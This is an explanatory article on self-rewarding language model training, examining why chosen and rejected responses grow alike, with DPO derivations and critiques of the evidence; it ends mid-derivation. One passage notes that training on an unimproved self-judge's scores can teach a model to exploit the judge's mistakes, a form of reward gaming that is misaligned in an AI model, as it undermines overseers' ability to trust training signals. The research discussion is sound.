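# How chosen and rejected responses grow alike in self-rewarding language model training

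## How a model makes its own training pairs

Self-rewarding training fine-tunes a large language model using feedback from the model itself. The model writes several answers to a prompt, scores them, and learns to prefer its highest-scored answer to its lowest. The updated model then repeats the cycle. Researchers at Meta and New York University introduced the method in January 2024 to avoid the cost and limits of human feedback. *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reported that the highest- and lowest-scored answers grow more alike over successive rounds, which would leave the model less and less to learn from.

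Developers normally fine-tune a language model on example answers that people wrote (supervised fine-tuning), then train it on human preferences. Annotators compare two answers to the same prompt, and training moves the model toward the kind they favour. In the standard method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers use these comparisons to train a separate reward model that predicts what annotators would prefer. They then freeze the reward model and use its scores to train the language model. In *Self-Rewarding Language Models*, Yuan, Pang and colleagues (2024) argued that this method is held back by the limited number and quality of human comparisons, and by a frozen reward model that cannot improve while the language model does. They proposed using one model both to write answers and to judge them.

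Each training pair contains a preferred answer, called the *chosen response*, and a *rejected response*. The model acts as the *judge* when it is prompted to score an answer. In these loops, the same network also writes the answers. A *round* is one pass of sampling, scoring and training.

### One round, step by step

The loop needs a model that already has some ability to answer questions and grade responses. Yuan and colleagues started from Llama 2 70B, a pretrained Meta model that they label M0, and fine-tuned it on two small sets drawn from Open Assistant, a public collection of conversations with human rankings. One set held 3,200 highly ranked human answers, and the other held 1,630 judging examples. Each judging example gives the model a question, a response and scoring instructions, and trains it to produce a short justification and a score. A model fine-tuned on the 3,200 answers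 generated these justifications and scores, and Yuan and colleagues kept those whose scores put the responses in the same order as the human rankings. Fine-tuning M0 on both sets produces M1. Human preferences influence later rounds only through this seed stage.

A separate, fixed model, Llama 2-Chat 70B, then wrote new prompts in the style of the seed data. M1 sampled four answers to each prompt, and these differ because sampling is partly random.

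Next, M1 judges each of its answers using a prompt that describes an additive five-point scale. A response earns one point for relevance, another for covering a substantial part of the question, and a third for answering the question's basic elements in a useful way. The fourth point is for a direct, comprehensive and well-organised answer that reads as an AI assistant's, and the fifth is for one "impeccably tailored to the user's question", with expert knowledge and nothing extraneous. M1 writes a justification of up to 100 words and then the total score.

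The wording of this rubric made a large difference to how well the model judged responses. Yuan and colleagues compared it with an older prompt that also used a scale from 1 to 5 but described each score as a separate grade of quality. A model that had seen no judging examples ranked pairs of responses as humans did 65.1% of the time with the additive rubric and 26.6% with the older prompt. Adding the judging examples to the seed data raised agreement under the additive rubric to 78.7%.

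Because the judge's output is sampled too, the same answer can get a 3 on one reading and a 4 on the next. Yuan and colleagues therefore took three judgments of each answer and averaged them. Suppose the prompt asks why the sky is blue, and the scores come out as follows (the numbers are invented):

| Response | Three scores | Average | What happens to it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4, 4, 5 | 4.33 | dropped |
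| B | 3, 4, 3 | 3.33 | dropped |
| C | 5, 4, 5 | 4.67 | chosen response |
| D | 2, 3, 3 | 2.67 | rejected response |

C and D become a training pair with a score gap of 2.00. A and B go unused, though A scored nearly as high as C. If all four had averaged 4.00, the prompt would have produced no pair, because the procedure discards ties. Each average comes from three whole-number scores, so averages differ in steps of a third. A gap of 0.33 is therefore enough to make a pair, and a gap that small may exist only because one judgment came out a point higher or lower.

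M1 generated and scored answers that yielded 3,964 pairs, and training M1 on those pairs produced M2. M2 then did the same, yielding 6,942 pairs, and training M2 on them produced M3. Yuan and colleagues count M1 as "Iteration 1", so only two of their three iterations are rounds of self-rewarding.

### What the training step does

The pairs go into direct preference optimization (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). DPO does without a separate reward model and adjusts the language model directly on the pairs, by minimising this loss:

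$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma\big(\beta\,(\Delta_w - \Delta_l)\big)\big], \qquad \Delta_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_i \mid x)} \quad \text{for } i = w,\, l$$

Here *x* is the prompt, *y_w* is the chosen response (the winner) and *y_l* is the rejected one (the loser). π_θ(*y* | *x*) is the probability that the model in training gives to response *y*, and π_ref(*y* | *x*) is the probability given by the *reference model*, a frozen copy against which DPO measures change. Δ_w and Δ_l are the changes in log-probability from the reference model to the model in training, for the chosen and rejected responses respectively. σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and 𝔼 is an average over the pairs. The constant β sets how strongly training keeps the model near the reference.

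The loss compares how much more probable the chosen and rejected responses have each become under the model than they were under the reference. It is low when the change for the chosen response exceeds the change for the rejected one by a wide margin.

At the start of a round the model and its reference are identical, so both ratios are 1, their logarithms are 0, and the loss is log 2, about 0.69, for every pair. Suppose that training then makes the chosen response 7.4 times as probable as it was (a log ratio of 2) and the rejected one a twentieth as probable (a log ratio of −3). With β at 0.1, β(Δ_w − Δ_l) is 0.1 × 5 = 0.5, the logistic function gives 0.62, and the loss falls to 0.47. Each update raises the probability of the chosen response relative to the rejected one. Rafailov and colleagues point out that the largest weights go to pairs that the model, relative to its reference, still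 ranks in the wrong order. Because the loss depends only on the difference between the log ratios, it can fall even when the chosen response becomes less probable, provided the rejected one's probability falls by a larger factor.

The judge's scores determine which response is *y_w* and which is *y_l*, but they do not appear in the formula. The loss therefore does not take into account whether the gap between the two scores is 2.00 or 0.33. Any difference in how the loss treats a strong pair and a weak one has to come from the two texts.

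Rafailov and colleagues intended the reference to be the model after supervised fine-tuning. In the self-rewarding loop, the reference changes each round. Wang and colleagues state that in their runs, model *i* is the reference for training model *i* + 1. Each round therefore keeps the model near where that round started, but nothing in the loss keeps later models near the seed model.

Yuan and colleagues saved a *checkpoint*, a copy of the model at some point in training, every 200 steps. To decide when to stop, they had Claude 2, a model from Anthropic, compare each checkpoint's answers on 253 validation prompts with those of the previous checkpoint. The original experiment therefore relied partly on an outside model, which helped determine when a round ended but not which answer won a pair.

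The researchers also tried training without rejected responses. They added 11,254 answers the judge had scored a perfect 5 to the supervised fine-tuning data. The resulting model won 29% of its comparisons with the baseline and lost 30%, and no configuration they tried did better. This is one negative result on one model, but it suggests that in this loop the model learns from the contrast between the chosen and rejected responses, and that good answers alone are not enough. It would therefore matter if that contrast faded.

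### Training the judge as well

In the loop described so far, DPO trains the model only on answers, not on judging. Yuan and colleagues found that its judging still improved somewhat, agreeing with human orderings 78.7% of the time for M1, 80.4% for M2 and 81.7% for M3. They guessed that a model that follows instructions better also follows judging instructions better.

In *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Wu, Yuan and colleagues argued that if a model's judging does not improve along with its responses, training on the judge's scores will soon stop helping, or will teach the model to exploit the judge's mistakes. They gave the same network another role, the *meta-judge*, which compares two judgments of a single response and picks the more accurate one.

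Their loop began with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a much smaller Meta model that could already follow instructions, so they fine-tuned it only on judging examples. In each round the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and judged every answer eleven times. They paired answers as Yuan and colleagues had, but added a rule that favours a shorter chosen response among those with similar scores, because answers otherwise lengthen from round to round.

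The data for training the judge came from the same eleven judgments. For each prompt, Wu and colleagues chose the answer whose scores varied most, because inconsistent scores show where the judge can improve. The meta-judge received the question, the answer, the rubric and two of the judgments, and had to pick the judgment that applied the rubric better and explain why. It compared every pair of judgments in both orders, making up to 110 comparisons for a single answer.

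Wu and colleagues swapped the order of the judgments because language models tend to favour a particular position. They also weighted the wins. If the judgment shown first wins 60% of the time overall, a win from first position counts 0.4 and a win from second position counts 0.6. They used the weighted results to give each judgment an Elo score, the type of rating used in chess. The judgment with the highest score became the chosen response and the one with the lowest became the rejected response. Both are answers to the judging prompt, so DPO can treat them like any other pair. They also removed pairs in which the winning judgment was too long.

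In the first two of the four rounds, DPO used both pairs of answers and pairs of judgments. In the last two it used only pairs of answers, so the judge received no dedicated training. By then the judge tended to give scores near the top of the scale, and Wu and colleagues write that the meta-judge's bias toward one position had persisted despite the weighting and hindered further improvement in the third round.

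### Three loops compared

Wang and colleagues also ran the plain self-rewarding loop, using the same five-point rubric, as a baseline for their own variant. Their variant uses older and newer copies of the model. The table compares their baseline with the two founding experiments.

| | Yuan and colleagues | Wu and colleagues | Wang and colleagues, plain loop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | Llama 2 70B | Llama-3-8B-Instruct | Llama 3.1 8B; also Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B |
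| Seed data | 3,200 answers, 1,630 judging examples | judging examples only | 5,000 answers, 1,871 judging examples |
| Self-rewarding rounds | 2 (Iterations 2 and 3) | 4 (Iterations 1 to 4) | 4 (Iterations 0 to 3) |
| Material per round | 3,964 pairs, then 6,942 | 5,000 prompts | 5,000 prompts |
| Responses per prompt | 4 | 7 | 7 |
| Judgments per response | 3 | 11 | not stated |
| Sampling temperature for responses | 0.7 | 0.8 | 1.0 |
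| β in DPO | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.1 |

A higher sampling temperature makes answers more random and varied, so drawing more samples at a higher temperature should widen the gap between the best and worst answers. Averaging more judgments gives finer and steadier scores. With whole-number scores, the average of three judgments moves in steps of a third of a point, and the average of eleven in steps of an eleventh. These differences limit how well results can be compared across experiments.

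### The early results, and how to read them

The usual automatic benchmark in this literature is AlpacaEval 2.0, which *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, 2024) describes and then amends. For each of 805 instructions, an evaluator built on OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo compares the tested model's answer with a baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. The win rate is the average probability that the evaluator prefers the tested model's answer, so a model that matches the baseline gets 50%.

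The weakness of the plain win rate is that it favors longer answers. Dubois and colleagues found that GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own ordinary answers was 22.9% when they told it to be as concise as possible and 64.3% when they told it to give as much detail as possible.

Their correction fits a logistic regression to the evaluator's preferences, with terms for the model, the difference in length between the two answers, and the difficulty of the instruction. They then set the length term to zero and recompute the average. The result, the *length-controlled win rate*, estimates how often the model would win if its answers were as long as the baseline's. In the same test of brevity and detail, it ranged from 41.9% to 51.6%, a much narrower range than before the correction. The correction also raised the rank correlation with human votes on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare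 anonymous models, from 0.94 to 0.98.

Yuan and colleagues reported plain win rates of 9.94% for M1, 15.38% for M2 and 20.44% for M3. With GPT-4 as evaluator, M3 beat M2 on 47.7% of prompts and lost on 12.5%. Yuan and colleagues also compared answers blind on 50 instructions, and the results were consistent with this. Gains on mathematics and reasoning were smaller. The answers also grew longer with each model, and plain win rates do not separate the effect of length from that of better content. Yuan and colleagues called the results preliminary, noted that they came from a single setting, and expected the improvement to level off in practice.

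Wu and colleagues reported that the length-controlled win rate rose from 22.9% for the untouched Llama-3-8B-Instruct to 39.4% after four rounds. Only part of that gain came from the meta-judge. Fine-tuning on judging examples before the first round had already raised the rate to 25.5%, and a plain self-rewarding loop with the same kind of length rule reached 35.5%. By these figures, the ordinary loop added about ten points and training the judge added about four, though the second estimate is rough because the two runs differed in how strongly they favoured short answers.

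The percentages are not comparable across papers, though comparisons within one paper are sounder. Yuan and colleagues and Wu and colleagues started from different models and reported different versions of the win rate. Wang and colleagues used GPT-4o as the evaluator, so their AlpacaEval figures are not comparable with either of the others.

These results are now dated, since they come from models from 2023 and 2024. In 2026 the strongest results in training without human labels come from mathematics and code, where a program can check the answer. Self-rewarding was meant for open-ended tasks, which *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes as still difficult because reliable rewards are hard to get. *Understanding and Mitigating the Fragility of Self-Rewarding Optimization* (Zhu, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) calls the record of self-rewarding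 methods mixed. In its experiments, the loop improved a model only while the model's scores agreed well enough with those of a stronger outside judge. Freezing the judge that produced the labels limited the damage from wrong ones.

### Two answers from one model

In preference training on human data, the pairs stay fixed, so a bad answer remains bad however good the model becomes. In the self-rewarding loop, the current model writes both answers and judges which is better. Wang and colleagues attribute the problem to this setup, because the model's worst answers improve along with its best.

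The selection rule offers some protection because it always takes the highest- and lowest-scoring answers. Drawing more answers widens the gap between them, but slowly. If the scores for one prompt followed a bell curve, the best and worst of four answers would lie about 2.1 standard deviations apart on average, and the best and worst of seven about 2.7. The average score doesn't affect this gap, so a model could write far better answers than before and still produce pairs with a wide gap, as long as its answers to the same prompt still varied in quality. But each round of DPO trains the model away from answers like the rejected one, and the next rejected response must come from the answers the model still writes.

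## Direct measurements of the two responses growing alike

Wang and colleagues ran the plain self-rewarding loop on Llama 3.1 8B for four rounds and compared the chosen and rejected responses in each. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in choosing the pairs, scored both responses, and the gap between their scores shrank ninefold over the four rounds. Wang and colleagues also measured the cosine similarity between the vectors that a language model's last layer produces for the two responses. This similarity rose as the score gap shrank.

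Using GPT-4o-mini as an outside evaluator was a sound choice because it stayed the same throughout. The judge inside the loop changes every round, so a smaller gap in its own scores might only reflect a change in how it scores.

The paper came out as a preprint in August 2025, and the machine-learning conference ICML lists it among its 2026 posters. The abstract there contains the same claim about convergence. No other group appears to have repeated the measurement. Wang and colleagues trained models from 3 to 70 billion parameters but report the score gap and the cosine only for the 8B model, without error bars.

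The result is best read as a large fall of uncertain size. Error bars matter here because a small error in the final gap can change the ratio a lot. If the gap fell from 0.9 to 0.1, and the final figure could be off by 0.05 either way, the fall would be anywhere from sixfold to eighteenfold. A ratio also leaves out the size of the gap, since falls from 0.9 to 0.1 and from 1.8 to 0.2 are both ninefold.

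### Why a score gap shrinks

The gap could shrink because the model's answers to a prompt have become more equal in quality, or because the judge has become worse at finding the best and worst of them. A simple model separates these causes. It is only an illustration, with made-up numbers:

$$\text{expected gap} = r \times d \times s$$

Here *s* is the spread of quality among the model's answers to one prompt, measured as the standard deviation of the evaluator's scores. *d* is the distance, in standard deviations, between the answers the judge ranks highest and lowest, again about 2.70 for seven answers on a bell curve. *r* is the correlation between the judge that selects the pair and the evaluator that measures the gap. If the two agree perfectly, *r* is 1 and the evaluator measures the whole distance. If their scores are unrelated, *r* is 0 and the average gap is zero however much the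 answers differ, because the judge is in effect picking two answers at random.

Several different histories produce the same ninefold fall:

| | *r* | *s* | Expected gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 0.60 | 0.50 | 0.81 |
| Last round, if the spread halves and agreement drops sharply | 0.13 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Last round, if only the spread falls | 0.60 | 0.056 | 0.09 |
| Last round, if only agreement falls | 0.067 | 0.50 | 0.09 |

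The gap can therefore shrink ninefold without a ninefold loss of variety. The answers in the bottom row still vary as much as before.

Spread and agreement would also tend to fall together even if the judge never got worse. Suppose the judge's score is the evaluator's score plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.67. When the spread is 0.50, the correlation is 0.60, as in the table's first row. If the spread falls to 0.15, errors of the same size hide more of the real differences between responses, and the correlation drops to 0.22. The expected gap is then 0.22 × 2.70 × 0.15, or about 0.09. The spread has shrunk by a factor of 3.3 and the gap by a factor of nine. Once the errors are much larger than the real differences, the gap shrinks roughly with the square of the spread.

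The scoring scales also affect *r* and *s*. If the judge scores most answers near the top of its scale, it can no longer rank them well, and *r* falls. If GPT-4o-mini does the same, *s* falls, because *s* measures the spread in GPT-4o-mini's scores. Readers might still see clear differences between answers that GPT-4o-mini rates equally.

Researchers could easily separate these causes by having the outside evaluator score all seven answers to each prompt, not just the two in the pair. The standard deviation of those scores would give *s*, and their correlation with the judge's scores would give *r*. Without those scores, the evidence about the judge's contribution is indirect. When Wang and colleagues replaced the self-judge with Auto-J 13B, a separate model trained to evaluate responses, the plain loop's best AlpacaEval win rate rose from 19.69% to 28.94%. This suggests the self-judge chose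 pairs less well than it could have, but it does not show that its choices got worse from round to round.

### What the cosine can and cannot detect

A language model represents each token (a word or part of one) as a vector, a long list of numbers that changes from layer to layer. The cosine of two vectors is their dot product divided by the product of their lengths. It is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles.

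The cosine can rise without the vectors getting any closer. The vectors (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1) have a dot product of 1 and each has length √2, so their cosine is 0.5. Raising the first number in each to 3 makes the dot product 9 and each length √10, so the cosine rises to 0.9. The difference between the two vectors is (0, 1, −1) in both cases, so the distance between them stays at about 1.41.

The first number stands for what the two responses share, such as their topic or an assistant's usual tone. Training that strengthened this common part would raise the cosine without changing the differences. Subtracting the common part from each vector gives (0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1) in both cases, with a cosine of 0. Another reason distance would have been a useful second measure is that Wang and colleagues' bound on the training signal depends on the distance between the vectors, not the angle.

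Wang and colleagues do not say which model produced the vectors. The cosines are comparable across rounds if a single fixed model processed all the responses. If each round's own model processed them, training could have changed how the model represents text in general, so that even an unchanged pair of responses would get a higher cosine from a newer model. Running one fixed set of pairs through every checkpoint would reveal any such drift.

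They also do not explain how they reduced a response of several hundred tokens to one vector. One common method is to take the vector of the final token. If that token is the marker that ends every response, the vectors may be similar whatever came before it. Another is to average the vectors of all the tokens. This makes the cosine sensitive to length, because averaging over more tokens cancels more of the variation specific to each response. Suppose each token's vector has a common part with a squared length of 1 and independent variation with a squared length of 100. Two responses of 200 tokens would then have a cosine of about 0.67, and two of 400 tokens about 0.80, even if their content overlapped no more. The effect is probably modest in practice. In the plain loop, answers to AlpacaEval prompts lengthened by about a fifth between the first round and the last, which in this example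 would raise the cosine only from 0.67 to 0.71.

The similarity curve also lacks a baseline, so it's unclear whether a cosine of 0.9 is unusually high or typical of any two responses from the same model. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a comparison that comes closer to supplying one. It takes 100 chosen and 100 rejected responses, each with its prompt, from the public preference dataset UltraFeedback and calculates the cosine for all 19,900 pairs. At each layer, it compares the average cosine for responses with the same label with the average for responses with opposite labels. For 300 pairs at layer 30, it also compares the cosine with the difference in a reward model's scores, which directly tests whether responses with similar vectors have similar quality.

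Most of those pairs combine answers to different prompts. For the self-rewarding loop, a better baseline would be two randomly picked answers to the same prompt from the same round. If their cosine rose as fast as that of the chosen and rejected responses, the model's answers would be growing alike in general. If it stayed flat, the cause would more likely be how the judge chose the pair.

### Records from related loops

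The closest thing to a second measurement comes from a model that takes images as well as text. In *Calibrated Self-Rewarding Vision Language Models*, Zhou, Fan and colleagues (2024) trained LLaVA-1.5 7B to describe pictures and answer questions about them. The model writes its responses one sentence at a time, and the method scores the candidate sentences at each step and keeps the best and worst. The complete responses with the highest and lowest total scores become the chosen and rejected responses for DPO.

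The loop is only loosely self-rewarding, because the model's own probability for a sentence has a weight of just 0.1 in the score. The other 0.9 goes to CLIP, a separate network that measures how well a text matches an image. CLIP does not change between rounds, and every round uses the same images and prompts, about 13,000 of them, so changes in the scoring or the prompts can explain little of what happens to the gap.

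Zhou and colleagues recorded the average reward of both responses over five rounds. Subtracting one from the other gives the gap:

| Round | Chosen response | Rejected response | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.4885 | 0.4551 | 0.0334 |
| 2 | 0.5040 | 0.4788 | 0.0252 |
| 3 | 0.5052 | 0.4789 | 0.0263 |
| 4 | 0.5055 | 0.4794 | 0.0261 |
| 5 | 0.5066 | 0.4799 | 0.0267 |

The gap between the chosen and rejected responses fell by about a quarter after the first round and then levelled off. Both responses improved, and at first the rejected one improved more, as Wang and colleagues' explanation would predict. But their explanation also implies that the gap should have kept closing.

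The contrast with the ninefold fall is smaller than it looks, because Zhou and colleagues measured the gap with the same score that selected the pairs. In the simple model, this makes *r* equal to 1, so the gap depends only on the spread of the scores. A judge's errors can keep its scores spread out even after most of the real differences have gone. In the earlier example with random errors, the outside evaluator's gap fell ninefold, from 0.81 to 0.09, but the gap in the judge's own scores would have fallen by only 18%, from 2.25 to 1.85. Similar changes in the answers could therefore produce a small fall in one record and a very large one in the other. Zhou and colleagues' search procedure may also have kept the gap wide, because it penalised candidates that resembled one another.

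They, by contrast, considered the narrowing helpful. On 500 examples, they found that chosen and rejected responses both matched their images better over three rounds, and that their average scores moved closer together. They thought this made the pairs harder to tell apart, "further strengthening the learning process". They had argued that preference data from human annotators or other models is less effective because the model being trained can easily distinguish the better answer. However, they did not test whether a narrower gap helps by training on pairs with wide and narrow gaps from the same round.

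Both views can be right, depending on whether the close pairs are still in the correct order. A pair of similar answers is a hard but useful example if the better one is labelled as chosen, but it teaches the model the wrong thing if the labels are reversed. In the example with random errors, the evaluator would agree with the judge's ordering of about 90% of pairs at the start and about two-thirds at the end. A fixed scorer such as CLIP also makes mistakes, but its scoring method does not change between rounds.

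Self-play fine-tuning (SPIN) produces a different kind of convergence, because the chosen response is always an annotated answer from a fixed dataset and only the rejected response comes from the current model. In *Triplets Better Than Pairs*, Wang, Sun and colleagues (2026), a different team from the one behind the ninefold result, argue that the advantage of the annotated answer fades over the rounds as the model learns to imitate it. If the two answers became identical, the loss would be the same for every possible model and could not guide training. This convergence is partly a sign of success, though, because SPIN trains the model to match the annotated answers. A self-rewarding loop has no fixed answer to match, so convergence in SPIN is weak evidence that responses also converge in self-rewarding training.

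Their experiments are more useful as a warning about what to measure. Many training runs record the DPO reward of each response, which is β times Δ in the DPO loss. Wang, Sun and colleagues found that annotated answers had higher rewards than generated ones even as they became less probable than them. Suppose the log-probability of an annotated answer rises from −300 to −290, while that of a generated answer falls from −200 to −205. With β set to 1, the rewards are 10 and −5, a gap of 15 in favour of the annotated answer, but the model is still far more likely to write the generated one. A wide gap in DPO rewards therefore does not prove that the responses differ in quality, or that the model is more likely to write the better one than the worse one.

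### Gains while the gap was closing

The 8B model kept improving as the gap shrank, though more slowly, which suggests it still had something to learn from. Wang and colleagues report a plain AlpacaEval win rate of 5.96% after supervised fine-tuning, then 10.99%, 15.71%, 17.08% and 19.69% after the four self-rewarding rounds. On Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult user requests, the score reached 9.4 in the third round and fell to 8.8 in the fourth, a drop smaller than the reported margin of error. A fading training signal would slow the gains, but gains also commonly slow in repeated training for other reasons.

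Results at other sizes do not follow one pattern. The 3B model hardly benefited from the plain loop, with its length-controlled win rate rising only from 2.99% before the first round to 3.37% after the fourth. The 70B model's Arena-Hard score went from 13.0 to 26.2, 29.2, 34.8 and 38.9, with larger gains in the last two rounds than in the second. An obvious next test would be to measure the score gap in both runs and see whether the responses stayed further apart in the 70B model, which kept improving.

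## What theory says about training on similar pairs

Wang and colleagues argue that a model learns less from a pair of similar responses than from a pair of different ones, because the DPO update shrinks as the two responses become more alike. This would make the growing similarity between chosen and rejected responses a problem for training. Their argument starts from the gradient of the DPO loss, which has one number for each model parameter, showing how a small change in that parameter would change the loss. Training moves each parameter a little in the direction that lowers the loss.

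Call the quantity inside the logistic function the margin, *m* = β(Δ_w − Δ_l). For one pair, the gradient is

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L} = -\,\beta\,\underbrace{\big(1-\sigma(m)\big)}_{\text{weight}}\;\underbrace{\big(g_w - g_l\big)}_{\text{direction}}, \qquad g_i = \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_i \mid x)$$

Here *g_w* and *g_l* are the gradients of the two responses' log-probabilities. The weight, a number between 0 and 1, comes from differentiating −log σ(*m*). The direction comes from differentiating *m*, and the reference model drops out of it because that model is frozen. The direction is a vector with one entry per model parameter, and it gets longer as *g_w* and *g_l* differ more.

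If the two responses were identical, *g_w* and *g_l* would be equal and the model would learn nothing from the pair. Wang and colleagues remove exact duplicates, so their argument is about pairs that are similar but not identical.

### A bound on the direction

Their main theoretical result is an inequality:

$$\|g_w - g_l\| \;\le\; C_{w,l}\,\|h_w - h_l\|$$

The vectors *h_w* and *h_l* are the model's internal representations of the two responses, the double bars denote length, and *C* is a finite constant that depends on the pair. Wang and colleagues conclude that the direction vanishes as the distance between the two vectors goes to zero. Since the weight never exceeds 1, the whole update would then vanish too, and training would stall.

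The proof has three steps. It first assumes a one-to-one map between responses and vectors, so that each response's gradient is a function of its vector. It then replaces the probability of a string with a probability density over vectors. The change-of-variables rule adds a correction factor for how the map stretches space, and the proof treats this factor as having no effect on the gradient. Finally, by the mean value theorem, the gradient changes between *h_l* and *h_w* by at most *C* times the distance between them, where *C* is the fastest rate of change along the straight line joining them.

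The first two steps don't fit language models. Wang and colleagues cap responses at 1,024 tokens, so the number of possible strings is finite, while the vectors fill a continuous space. Each string could still have its own vector, but the string's probability would not be a density, and a vector has no derivative with respect to a string. Even if one overlooks this, the correction factor has no effect on the gradient only if the map from strings to vectors stays fixed during training. The network being trained computes that map, so the map changes.

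A looser version of the proof could avoid densities, but the constant *C* would still be a problem. For any two responses with different vectors, the inequality holds if *C* is the length of the direction divided by the distance between the vectors. Because it holds for every such pair, it doesn't show that the model learns less from close pairs. To show that, the proof would need a constant that does not grow as the pairs get closer, but it shows only that *C* is finite for each pair.

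A simple case shows that the constant can grow without limit. In *A Common Pitfall of Margin-based Language Model Alignment* (Yuan, Zeng and colleagues, 2024), a different team from the one that introduced self-rewarding analyses a model in which only the last layer learns and each response is one token long. The chosen response might be "Positive" and the rejected one "Negative". Let *h* be the vector from which the model predicts that token, and suppose it considers *M* tokens equally likely. The squared length of each gradient is then (*M* − 1)/*M* times ‖*h*‖², and their dot product is −‖*h*‖²/*M*. The squared length of the direction is therefore

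$$\|g_w-g_l\|^2 = 2\cdot\frac{M-1}{M}\|h\|^2 + \frac{2}{M}\|h\|^2 = 2\,\|h\|^2$$

The model computes *h* from the prompt, before it writes either response. The direction has length √2‖*h*‖ regardless of the vectors for the two finished responses, even if those vectors are almost identical. *C* would have to be at least 0.71‖*h*‖ if the vectors were 2 apart, and at least 71‖*h*‖ if they were 0.02 apart.

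The same reasoning casts doubt on the example that Wang and colleagues rely on, a pair of paraphrases. A response's log-probability is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, so its gradient is also a sum over tokens. Two paraphrases can have the same meaning and similar vectors but share few tokens in the same places. Wherever their tokens differ, they add to the direction, and there is no obvious reason for these contributions to cancel. The direction is more likely to be short when the responses use the same tokens in similar contexts.

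Even a sound version of the theorem would need the distance to go to zero. Wang and colleagues measured the cosine, which can rise while the distance stays the same. If all the vectors had the same length *L*, the distance would be *L*√(2(1 − cosine)), which shrinks slowly as the cosine rises. At a cosine of 0.9 the vectors are still 0.45*L* apart, and halving that distance takes a cosine of 0.975.

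### The weight at the start of a round

A second argument in the paper's appendix is that as the best and worst answers converge in quality, the margin approaches zero, the weight approaches 0.5 and the signal fades.

But the margin is zero at the start of every round, because the model and its reference are then identical. Every pair therefore has a weight of 0.5, even one that sets an excellent answer against gibberish. This is a substantial weight, half the maximum, and it falls only once the model has begun to make the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one.

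The appendix then claims that the paper's remedy keeps the gradient strong by keeping the margin large and positive. In the formula, however, the gradient's weight shrinks as the margin grows, from 0.5 at a margin of 0 to about 0.12 at 2 and less than 0.01 at 5. The same appendix says earlier that the weight approaches zero when the model is confident and correct. A large margin at the end of a round can mean that the model has learned a lot from its pairs, but it cannot explain why the gradient would stay strong.

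The weight may offset part of the loss for close pairs. In plain gradient descent, a small step on one pair raises its margin in proportion to the square of the direction's length. If one pair's direction is half as long as another's, its margin grows about a quarter as fast, so its weight stays near 0.5 for longer.

The claim about the direction is therefore the substantial part of the theory. Recording the direction's length in each round would test it directly. Wang and colleagues report the score gap and the cosine, but no gradients.

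### Where distance does control the update

The best evidence that close pairs produce weak updates comes from reward models, which have a final layer, the score head, that turns the last vector *h* into a single score. Their usual loss, the Bradley-Terry loss, has the same form as the DPO loss, with the difference between the two scores in place of the margin. *When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) derives the gradient of this loss. For the score head, the size of the gradient is exactly the prediction error times ‖*h_w* − *h_l*‖, the distance between the two responses' vectors. For the rest of the network, this distance gives only an upper bound on the gradient's size, and only if the network is smooth enough.

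The relation also held on real pairs. Within each group of pairs with nearly the same prediction error, the gradient grew with distance. On RewardBench, a test set for reward models, the two responses were closest together in the reasoning pairs, which also had the smallest gradients. A reasoning pair might contain a correct program and a copy with one fatal error.

Xie and colleagues' remedy, NormBT, divides each pair's loss by the distance between its two responses, measured relative to a running average. For one small model, accuracy on the reasoning pairs rose from 75.41% to 80.71%. Across two models and two training sets, the average gain on reasoning was about five points. These close pairs therefore contained useful information that ordinary training underused. When they used cosine similarity instead of distance, reasoning accuracy was 75.37%, no better than with the ordinary loss.

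This result carries over only partly to the self-rewarding loop. The exact part of the derivation depends on a score head, which a language model trained with DPO doesn't have. Xie and colleagues also have well-curated pairs in mind, whereas in a self-rewarding loop the model labels the pairs itself, so strengthening the updates from close pairs would also strengthen the effect of its labeling mistakes.

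### Does the optimizer make up the difference?

Adam, the optimizer that developers most often use for language models, divides each parameter's step by the typical size of that parameter's recent gradients. If every gradient in a round were nine times smaller, the steps would therefore hardly change. Wang and colleagues do not say which optimizer they used, but if they used Adam, uniformly smaller gradients would not by themselves stall training.

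Whether smaller gradients lead to smaller steps depends largely on whether Adam keeps its averages between rounds. At its common settings, Adam averages squared gradients over roughly the last thousand steps. A round in Wang and colleagues' experiments has at most 5,000 pairs in batches of 32, or 157 steps. If Adam starts each round with no history, it adjusts to the smaller gradients at once. If it keeps its averages from the previous round, they will still reflect the older, larger gradients throughout the new round, so the steps will be smaller.

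Adam also can't rebalance the pairs within a batch, because it receives only their combined gradient. If the responses in a few pairs are far apart and those in the rest are close, the few distant pairs dominate that gradient. Xie and colleagues found a similar limitation with gradient clipping, which limits the size of the whole update. Clipping raised average accuracy from 72.25% to 72.69%, while reweighting individual pairs raised it to 73.57%.

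An optimizer also cannot correct wrong labels. Suppose every pair's gradient has the same size and lies along the same line, with the label setting its direction. If 90% of the labels are right, the wrong ones reduce the average gradient to 80% of its full size. If only two-thirds are right, it falls to a third. Adam can restore the size of the step, but more of the step will then come from noise. Wrong labels could therefore slow progress even if each pair's gradient kept its full size.

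### When the chosen response becomes less likely too

A small step mostly wastes a pair, but a badly aimed one can make the model worse. As the earlier account of DPO noted, the loss can fall even while the chosen response becomes less probable. Yuan, Zeng and colleagues worked out when this happens. After one small step of plain gradient descent, the two log-probabilities change by approximately

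$$\delta_w \approx k\,\big(\|g_w\|^2 - g_w\!\cdot g_l\big), \qquad \delta_l \approx k\,\big(g_w\!\cdot g_l - \|g_l\|^2\big)$$

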